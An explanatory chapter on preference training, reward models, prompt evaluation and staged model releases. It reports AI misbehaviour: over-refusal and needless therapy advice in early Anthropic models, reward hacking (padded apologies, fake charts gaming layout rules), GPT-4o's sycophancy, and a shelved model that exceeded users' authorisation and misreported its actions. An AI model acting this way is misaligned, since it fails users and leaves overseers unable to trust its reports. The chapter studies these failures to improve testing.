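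Next, practitioners fit a *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and a reply and gives out a score. Nobody tells it what the scores should be. Training adjusts them until they predict people's choices through this formula, where r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73.

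| Score difference | Predicted share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score would change none of them, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself. The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when she chose B. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the total loss is lowest when the difference is about 1, so the scores can reflect how much people disagree.

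People also make careless mistakes, even when one option is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

In the third step, the reward model stands in for the person. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Meta used two methods. With *rejection sampling*, the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. *Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the model after each batch of scored answers. The reward in Meta's version includes a penalty:

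reward = reward-model score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed since training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.01, a reply with a score of 3.0 and a distance of 40 is worth 2.6 after the penalty, while a more ordinary reply with a score of 2.8 and a distance of 10 is worth 2.7. Training then favours the second reply, despite its lower score.

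Finally, people compare replies from the newly trained model, and the cycle starts again. For Meta's largest model, each PPO update took about 330 seconds and a run had 200 to 400 updates, so a run took about 18 to 37 hours. New comparisons arrived in weekly batches, so computing accounted for only part of the time each cycle took.

### Why old comparisons lose value

Suppose the company's first drafts are often rude. People pick the politer draft in most pairs, and the reward model learns to give polite drafts higher scores. After a few rounds of training, every draft is polite, and the important difference is whether the reply states the refund rules correctly. The old comparisons include few pairs that differ only in this respect, so the reward model has had little chance to learn to score correctness.

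*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models are more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts. This is a problem because training a language model on preferences changes its responses. Even if customers keep sending the same emails, the reward model has to score replies increasingly unlike those it learned from.

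Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 what can happen without new comparisons. Their system normally ran three processes at once: a program practised its task, people compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was refitted to their choices. The researchers call these processes asynchronous because none waited for the others. Amershi and colleagues use the same word for slow rounds of feedback, but here the feedback was quick. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people usually answered in three to five. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

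The researchers then tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The comparisons in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure. They covered only early play and captured only part of what makes a player good.

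Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to language models at Anthropic. About once a week, they trained a new reward model and a new language model, then had crowdworkers talk to the latest models and compare their responses. This training makes a model's answers less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

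The later models were better, but they had also learned from more data with better settings. To isolate the effect of fresh comparisons, the researchers trained two models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. The first learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. The second learned from equal shares of those comparisons, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had selected, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The experiment covered only helpfulness and one pair of training runs, but it is good evidence that fresh comparisons help by more than adding data. Old comparisons still have some value, since they made up a third of the better mixture.

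People's choices also get harder for the reward model to predict with each round. In Bai and colleagues' project, the final reward model agreed with people on 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% from the selected responses and 67% from the weekly rounds. *Llama 2* suggests that this may be because answers closer in quality are harder to rank. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they saw almost no difference. As a model improves, more pairs contain two good answers, so practitioners may need more human work for each further gain.

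Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons and trained five successive versions of a language model. It warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly unless the reward model learns from the latest version's answers. But up to the third version, Meta trained each language model only on answers from the version just before it, which made the third worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions. It reported considerable improvement but gave no figures.

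### How training exploits the reward model

A reward model can score most replies accurately and still be a poor training target. Suppose 100 replies are equally good, but their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring reply will on average score 2.5 points too high. The same selection bias makes the best of fifty candidates look better than it is, but training searches through far more replies than any engineer could test.

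Some errors are also systematic. If the better replies in the old comparisons tended to be longer, the reward model may score longer replies higher, and the language model will learn to write three-paragraph apologies. Its score rises while customers like its replies less, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

Bai and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and checked its responses with the second. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. The language model had learned to produce responses that exploited errors specific to the first reward model. This check can't reveal errors that both halves share. If most crowdworkers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant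 right one, both reward models will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

Earlier in the same project, many models gave exaggerated answers to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmful requests. Their data made this worse because crowdworkers trying to provoke the model had picked the *more* harmful of two responses, which showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful response would look like. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

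Companies can also use feedback from a model's users, such as thumbs-up clicks. This feedback can reward flattery, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this kind of exploitation. Meta also compared its reward model with a more general one trained on public data and found that the two had not diverged. The *Llama 2* report suggests that the frequent updates may have helped. If so, new comparisons both teach the reward model about better replies and let people mark down replies that exploited its errors.

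### People, AI graders and automatic checks

People made most of the comparisons in the projects from 2017 to 2023, but practitioners now combine several kinds of feedback. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes reward models trained on preferences, rules that a program can check, and scores from another language model acting as a judge.

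Automatic checks work when a program can recognise success, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends them wherever possible. The program gives the same score every time, uses almost no resources, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. However, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the score is usually just right or wrong, so a model that almost never succeeds gets little information about how to improve. For the email company, a program could check that a reply contains the case number, but not that it is tactful.

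*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, describes how one team combined these methods. Programs checked logic, code and instruction following. For science and mathematics, the team used a model to check answers, which gave results about 2% better on average than a standard answer-matching program. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model trained on preference pairs compared each response with a fixed reference response. A second checker reduced the reward when the reward model had reached the right preference through faulty reasoning. For long research reports, an AI judge rated each item on a list of criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

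A list of criteria like this is called a *rubric*. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common way to turn one into a reward:

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria the response meets ÷ sum of the positive weights

For the refund emails, the head of support might give 5 points for answering the question, 3 for stating when the money will arrive, and −4 for promising something the rules don't allow. A reply that answers the question but makes such a promise and doesn't say when the money will arrive scores (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or about 0.13. A reply that meets both positive criteria and makes no such promise scores 1. She sets the points, and the AI judge only decides which criteria each reply meets.

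Combining several kinds of feedback can work better than using one. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model with rubric scores, an overall score and checks run by code. Using all three gave the strongest and most stable results on a test of instruction following. That test has many rules a program can check, so it may favour a reward that includes such checks.

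Models can learn to exploit rules too. *CogEvol* (2026) describes training a model to produce lesson slides, with 60% of the reward from a model that looked at the slide and 40% from layout rules. The rules went through five versions, each closing a gap that the slide-making model had just learned to exploit. At one point it made fake charts out of styled text, which the rules for charts didn't cover. Practitioners weren't grading individual slides, but they had to notice this trick before they could add a penalty for it.

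*Reward Engine* (2026) proposes finding gaps in the reward before training. Its system tests the reward on examples designed to fool it, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier examples, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. Freezing makes scores from different days comparable, but it also lets any trick the tests missed keep earning points until the next revision.

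These reports name the kinds of feedback but not the share of each, so they don't show how much now comes from people. The answer would also depend on what one counts. If the head of support writes one rubric and an AI judge applies it to a million replies, almost all the scores come from the judge, but she decided what a good reply is. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes a similar point about AI graders for specialised fields, whose rewards still depend on human records, conversations and standards. People can now contribute by writing and correcting the standard, whereas they once had to judge outputs one pair at a time.

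### Growing the tests along with the prompt

Changing a prompt requires no reward model or training run, but finding out whether the change helped can still be slow, as Lee and Kahng (2026) learned when they interviewed five practitioners for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*. The practitioners were building products such as banking chatbots and call summarisers, and most preferred editing prompts to training because it was faster and cheaper. They usually judged an edit by looking at a few outputs. On one team, three developers typed in about 100 queries over an hour or two and accepted the prompt if the results looked good. Another practitioner said that proper human review was possible only about once a month.

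Lee and Kahng built a tool that adds to the test set whenever someone finds a failure. The model generates inputs that the current prompt might handle badly. In their example, a banking chatbot refuses to explain how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, because it misclassifies this as a question about employment. The user marks the answer as wrong and gives a reason. The tool then writes three similar questions to show her whether her reason applies to other cases. After she labels them, the tool suggests a change to the prompt. It then runs the new prompt on every saved case and shows the old and new answers side by side, with provisional grades from an AI judge given her earlier labels.

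To test the tool, the researchers asked 16 university students in South Korea to write prompts for moderating comments on a campus forum and a restaurant review site. Each student used the full tool for one site and a plain editor for the other, spending up to ten minutes on each. The students then labelled 20 real comments by their own standards, and the researchers checked how well the model's decisions matched their labels.

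| | Plain editor | Full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the student's labels (F1 score) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Test cases at the end | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of test cases that exposed a failure | 27% | 52% |
| Prompt versions saved | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Words in the final prompt | 81 | 111 |

The *F1 score* combines the share of flagged comments that the student considered problems with the share of the student's problem comments that the model flagged. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.024). Students saved about the same number of versions with both tools, so the better results probably didn't come from making more edits.

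The scores are sensitive to single comments, however. Suppose a student considers six of the 20 comments problems. If the model flags four of them and one harmless comment, its F1 score is 0.73. If it misses one more problem, the score falls to 0.60, a drop about as large as the average difference between the two tools. The plain editor also lacked both the extra test cases and the suggested changes to the prompt, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped students more.

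Simulations give some evidence on that question. Lee and Kahng replaced the students with programs that applied fixed moderation rules. One round of the full process raised accuracy on the 20 comments from 40% to 50%, compared with 43% when they left out the reasons and the similar cases. In a longer simulation, accuracy rose from 41% to 52% after the first round, reached 59% after the seventh and then levelled off. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on these yes-or-no decisions, so the improved prompts still performed poorly. Real people can also explain subtler rules than these programs could, and they may change their minds.

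### Eight cases fixed and five broken

Suppose the engineer tests the reply prompt on 100 saved emails, and 70 of the drafts pass. The head of support finds the replies to billing questions too curt, so the engineer adds "Be warm, and offer to put things right." Now 73 drafts pass. The total suggests a small improvement, but 13 results have changed:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
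| Old prompt passes | 65 | 5 |
| Old prompt fails | 8 | 22 |

The eight repaired drafts were curt and are now friendly. In the five broken ones, the model promises refunds that the company doesn't owe. If a false promise costs the company more than 1.6 times as much as a curt reply, the new prompt is worse overall. If it costs three times as much, the new prompt gains 8 points and loses 15.

The total also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If each changed result were equally likely to be a repair or a break, 13 changes would split eight to five or more unevenly about 58% of the time. So the engineer can't conclude from the three-point gain that the prompt will do better on new emails. She can learn more by reading the 13 changed drafts, because all five new failures have the same cause. She could replace "offer to put things right" with "explain what the company can do under its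 refund rules" and run all 100 cases again. If she checked only the five broken cases, she might not notice if the billing replies had become curt again.

In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) found much larger trade-offs when testing two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model attempted 90 tasks with a simple baseline prompt and four variations. Thirty tasks involved extracting information in a strict format, 30 involved answering questions from a supplied text with citations, and 30 involved following other instructions, such as writing a given number of bullet points. The table shows how many tasks Qwen passed with four of the five prompts; the totals are sums of the three columns.

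| Prompt for Qwen 2.5 | Extraction | Answers with citations | Instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full "improved" prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| Guidance written to avoid conflicts | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

Adding generic rules to the prompt changed the total by only two tasks, but extraction improved by 18 and answers with citations got worse by 17. Even the prompt with the best total lost five answers with citations, so a company that uses the model to answer customers' questions from its manuals would be better off with the baseline.

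The same rules had a different effect on Llama 3, which went from 19 cited answers to 22. That change is small enough to be luck, but Qwen's drop from 26 to 9 is too large for that. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's pass rate was 70–95% before the rules and 17–48% after. The engineer should therefore test a prompt again when she changes the underlying model, even if the prompt stays the same. The principle that changing anything changes everything applies here too, although no weights were changed.

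Commey is cautious about generalizing the results. Most of the extraction gain came from a weak baseline, under which the models often wrapped the data in explanations or formatting. The citation check looks for a citation mark and certain expected words, so it doesn't test whether an answer is true or supported by the source. Commey also wrote the tasks, prompts and checks alone, partly from templates, and ran each case once. Larger models may cope better with extra rules. The experiment shows that a prompt can help one task and badly harm another, but not how often this happens in real products.

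### Criteria drift

Pass and fail counts are comparable only if the standard stays the same, and people often revise their standard while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic graders. In the sample task, a language model listed the people, organisations and other named things in 100 tweets.

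The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered what their criteria were by grading. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After they saw how common this was, they wanted to require only that *most* items be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that some lists had "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether a name from a hashtag counted at all.

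Adding a criterion usually means the person has learned something about the task. Loosening one is harder to interpret. The two practitioners may have realised their first rule was unreasonable, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes, as the head of support might stop caring about the difference between threatening to cancel and cancelling. Forcing people to be consistent doesn't solve this. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, only to match earlier grades.

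Drift in a grader's standards can reverse the apparent result of a prompt edit. Suppose the head of support passes 70 of 100 drafts on Monday. While grading, she decides that every reply about a refund must say when the money will arrive. On Wednesday, she grades 100 drafts from a new prompt and passes 66, so the new prompt looks worse. But if she graded Monday's drafts again by the new rule, only 60 would pass, which makes the new prompt six points better. To compare the prompts fairly, she should write down the new rule, mix the two sets of drafts, hide which prompt produced each one, and grade them all again.

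In preference training, old comparisons also lose value when annotators' standards drift. If annotators used one standard in January and another in June, a reward model trained on both sets will learn a compromise that nobody chose. Regrading a million comparisons is rarely practical.

Lee and Kahng's later experiment fits this account but doesn't test it directly. Twelve of their 16 students agreed or strongly agreed that the full tool had clarified their policy decisions, compared with six for the plain editor. But the students labelled the 20 comments only after they had finished writing the prompt. Their better agreement with the model could mean that the prompt moved closer to their standards, that their standards moved closer to the model's behaviour, or both. Asking them to label the same comments before and after writing the prompt would have helped to separate these explanations.

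### Checking the AI grader

Teams that edit prompts several times a day can't have people grade every output, so they often use an AI grader. Commey roughly estimates that grading 1,000 outputs costs over $1,000 with people and $10 to $50 with a language model. But the grader is also a language model with a prompt, so it can fail in the same ways as the model it grades. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which AI graders favoured an answer because of its position in the list. They also cite a widely shared claim that GPT-4 could ace an MIT exam, which other researchers debunked within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded itself.

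EvalGen addresses this by having people check the graders. A language model suggests criteria and writes several graders for each one, some as code and some as prompts for an AI judge. While the graders run, a person marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool then compares each grader with the person's marks on two measures. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that it fails. For each criterion, the tool picks the grader with the highest coverage among those with a false failure rate of at most 20%.

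Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are bad, and a grader fails 15 of them along with 8 of the 80 good ones. Its coverage is 75% and its false failure rate is 10%. Even with these rates, about a third of the drafts it fails are good, and an engineer who reads only the failed drafts will miss the five bad ones that passed.

The practitioners liked EvalGen as a starting point, but their ratings of how well its graders matched their own grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. When a criterion could be written as code, some wanted to read the code and choose the best version themselves. They found AI judges harder to trust because they couldn't correct them as easily, and one was very sceptical about using them in a running product. Code could also apply the wrong reading of a criterion. For example, two participants got the same check for hashtags, which looked for the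 # symbol. It suited the one who wanted "#Nike" listed as "Nike" but not the one who didn't want the name listed at all.

A grader is especially unreliable for judging a model trained against it, because the model may have learned to exploit the grader's errors. Meta's results for *Llama 2* show how much the choice of judge can matter. Automatic judges put its chat model clearly ahead of ChatGPT. Meta's own reward models gave it a wider margin than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. People found the two models about equally good, with the largest Llama 2 chat model winning 36% of comparisons, tying 31.5% and losing 32.5%. The human comparison used different prompts and may have treated ties differently, so the figures don't measure GPT-4's error exactly.

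*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* uses one AI judge to supply the training rewards and another to evaluate the finished model. Its title implies that training can tolerate a judge that makes mistakes, but the paper doesn't establish which kinds of mistake harm training. Random errors are probably less dangerous than a consistent preference that a model can learn to satisfy, and using two AI judges helps less if they share such a preference. The head of support should therefore grade a random sample of drafts herself, including some that the AI grader passed, and repeat this whenever the prompt, the model or her own criteria change.

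## Deciding whether to release a new version

Suppose drafts from a new version of the email company's reply model pass on nearly all the saved emails. The team still doesn't know how the model will handle next week's emails or how customers will react to its replies. Many companies find out by releasing a new version in steps, with someone deciding after each step whether to continue.

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers about running models in real products, and ten described releasing in stages. Their companies usually had one to four stages, with names such as "canary", "shadow" and "A/B". Retraining ran automatically, but the engineers read the test results and approved each move to the next stage themselves. The researchers had expected software to handle most of this work.

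### The steps of a release

The table shows one way for the email company to divide the work. In some industries, the change would also need legal approval.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Failures on saved emails | Problems nobody has written a test for | Engineer |
| Hands-on testing | Odd tone and other faults without a score | Rare faults, and effects that take weeks to appear | Head of support |
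| Shadow running | Crashes, delays and bad replies to current emails | Customers' reactions | Engineer and head of support |
| Staged rollout | Common or severe problems, while few customers have the new version | Rare or slow harms | Engineer on duty |
| A/B test | Average changes in whatever the company measures | Everything it doesn't measure | Product manager |

Offline tests have to change over time. Ten of the interviewed engineers studied failures in the running product and added similar cases to their validation data, the examples they use to check new versions. At one company, every failed prediction goes into a queue that three people review weekly, and analysts then collect more data like the failures. Another engineer groups examples by the kind of error and builds a separate validation set for each group where the model does badly. Updating the data keeps the tests relevant,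 but engineers have to run older models on the current set before comparing their scores with a new model's.

In *hands-on testing*, people use the new version and judge it for themselves. An engineer on a customer-service chatbot told Shankar and colleagues about a sandbox where staff could pretend to be customers, say offensive things and see whether the chatbot swore back. People can notice a problem before anyone has a name for it, but they can read only a limited number of replies. If a fault appears in one reply out of 1,000, a tester who reads 200 replies has an 18% chance of seeing it.

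In *shadow running*, the new version receives real inputs, but the company doesn't use its outputs. If the model drafts replies to customer emails, each incoming email goes to both the old and new versions. The support agent sees the old version's draft, while the new version's draft goes into a log for the team to read. Customers never see the new drafts, so the team can't learn how customers would have responded to them. If the model can also issue refunds, the shadow version needs a simulated refund system, which may not behave like the real one.

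*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method for chat models. Researchers take past conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening part, and have the candidate model write the next response. The aim is to estimate how often bad behaviour will occur after release, which is hard to do with ordinary test prompts because they are unrepresentative and usually recognisable as tests. According to The Decoder, the method predicted trends in errors correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started using the method in safety reviews. But the person in the old conversation can't reply to the new response, so the method is a poor guide to problems that build up as a user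 and a model influence each other.

A *staged rollout* gives the new version to a small share of users and then enlarges the share. Suppose the email company has 100,000 customers and the new model makes a costly false promise to two in every 1,000. If the company starts with 1% of customers, about two will receive one, compared with 200 if everyone gets the new version at once. There is an 86% chance of at least one case in the first stage, but someone still has to notice it.

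Early users may also differ from everyone else. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a release that started with businesses so that they could fix security weaknesses. This limits who can misuse a powerful model, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison between versions, because businesses and private customers use models differently. An *A/B test* solves this problem by randomly assigning users to the old or new version.

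The company also has to decide what the A/B test should measure. Eight of the interviewed engineers said that before the first release they agreed with managers, analysts or customers on a product metric, such as how often people click or how many stop using the product. The engineers moved a change to later stages only if it improved the metric. At one company, the product team had to validate every change, and a model could go to everyone once it led significantly more people to subscribe. Such a rule stops engineers from releasing a model that is more accurate but no more useful. However, subscriptions can rise for reasons that are bad for customers.

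*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. Five of the engineers kept an older or simpler model ready for this purpose. One said his company had sometimes accepted a less profitable model to keep something running. The engineer on duty should be able to order a rollback without waiting for a meeting, because every hour of delay exposes more customers to the fault. But a rollback doesn't cancel the refund promises that customers have already received.

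### How many users an A/B test needs

Serious harms are often rare, so a small A/B test can easily miss them. Suppose the old model harms one user in 1,000, and the company wants to know whether the new one harms two. A common formula for the number of users in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm under the old and new versions. The 1.96 comes from choosing 5% significance, which means that if the two versions were equally harmful, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% *power*, which means that if the harm really had doubled, the test would detect it 80% of the time. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the calculation is

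n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

Each group therefore needs about 23,500 users. The company should expect about 24 harmed users in the old group and 47 in the new one, so it would learn about the problem at the cost of harming roughly 23 extra people. This is a good reason to catch as much as possible in the earlier steps. The number of users rises quickly when the difference is smaller:

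| Harm per 1,000 users, old version | Harm per 1,000 users, new version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 2 | 23,500 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 78,400 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1,650,000 |

With only 5,000 users in each group, the test would detect a doubling about 25% of the time. A team that found no significant difference would have learned very little about safety.

These figures hold only if the company notices every case of harm. If its reviewers or AI grader catch only half the cases, the measured rates are 0.5 and 1 per 1,000, and each group needs about 47,000 users. If the company doesn't measure the harm at all, a larger test will only make the team more certain about the things it does measure, such as whether customers come back. If customers enjoy the harmful behaviour, the team might become more confident in the wrong decision.

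### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update.

OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it for release. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give a response a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment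 was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. The main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5. Two new signals each give the honest reply 4 points and the flattering one 9. If an engineer adds either new signal alone with a weight of 20%, the honest reply still wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If she adds both at 20% each, the main signal's weight falls to 60%, and the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4.

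OpenAI's offline test results for the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions, but released it because users had responded well.

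For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Both can be true if the team discussed the problem but left it out of the formal results. In that case, OpenAI also needed a better way to get such warnings to the people making the decision.

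OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It monitored the model over the weekend, while users complained publicly about the flattery, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that day, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. By late Tuesday, all users had an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

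OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update too fast to protect many people from its sycophancy. It finished the rollout before the two days of monitoring, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A slower rollout would have reduced exposure only if OpenAI had recognised the sycophancy in the smaller group. OpenAI had already missed the problem in the A/B test, and a larger test of the same kind would probably have shown again that people liked the model.

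The rollback also restored a version with some of the same sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its late-March update to keep that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, although chief executive Sam Altman had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

In its account, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and false statements as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
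- It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow its published rules for their behaviour.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model and give feedback before release.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Should testers be able to block a release?

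In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. The testers had noticed something that none of the measurements covered, so a veto would have prevented the release. But the case can't show how often testers object to updates that would have been fine, and those updates don't lead to public investigations.

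Suppose a company considers 50 updates, and five have a serious fault that its tests don't measure. Testers object to four of the faulty updates and to nine of the 45 good ones. Blocking all 13 is still worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than 2.25 times as much harm as holding back a good one. That seems likely for a model that hundreds of millions of people ask for personal advice, but it may not be for a tool that sorts holiday photographs.

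Some objections will also reflect the testers' taste, so product teams can't simply let whoever objects most strongly decide. OpenAI says that some of its testers were more concerned about the change in GPT-4o's tone and style than about sycophancy. People can get attached to an old style even when the new version is safer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5 safer.

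Hands-on testing can also miss a fault. In early 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, worse. One was an instruction to write less. Combined with other prompt changes, this reduced the quality of its code. Anthropic added the instruction on 16 April and removed it on 20 April. The company had begun investigating user complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) explains that staff were using different builds from the public, one fault appeared only in old sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Giving testers a veto wouldn't have helped, because they hadn't found the problems. Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public version, run broader tests after every change to the system prompt, and release changes more gradually.

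A better rule might be to delay a release until the team has investigated any objections. If testers feel that a new model is too eager to please, the team could collect 200 messages in which people describe bad plans and have the old and new versions answer them. Reviewers who don't know which version wrote each reply could then mark the ones that praise the plan. If the new version praises the plan in 60 replies and the old one in 20, the team has strong evidence that the testers are right. If there is no difference, the testers may just dislike the new style. OpenAI could have started from a sycophancy test that Anthropic developed in 2022.

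This rule depends on testers being able to say roughly what is wrong. When they can't, the team has to either release the model to a very small group or wait, and the choice should depend on how much damage a mistake could do.

### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

OpenAI did add tests for sycophancy, which its April tests had missed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, which used a random sample of the models' responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

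However, these figures come from OpenAI, which had used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so a similar grader could overrate the model. Outside research does suggest that the models improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions a study involving researchers from City University of New York and King's College London, which found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The research group Transluce found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But better training could explain these improvements without any change in how OpenAI approves releases.

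The GPT-5 card says that a related harm, emotional dependence, was still hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be uncommon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance, created for an update in October 2025. In the same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company therefore still had a strong reason to favour a version that people came back to more often.

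There is better evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model was also better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product. But OpenAI had test results showing both behaviour problems, whereas in April 2025 it had only the testers' impressions, so the Astra decision doesn't show whether such impressions would be enough to stop a release today.

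## Monitoring and updating a system after launch

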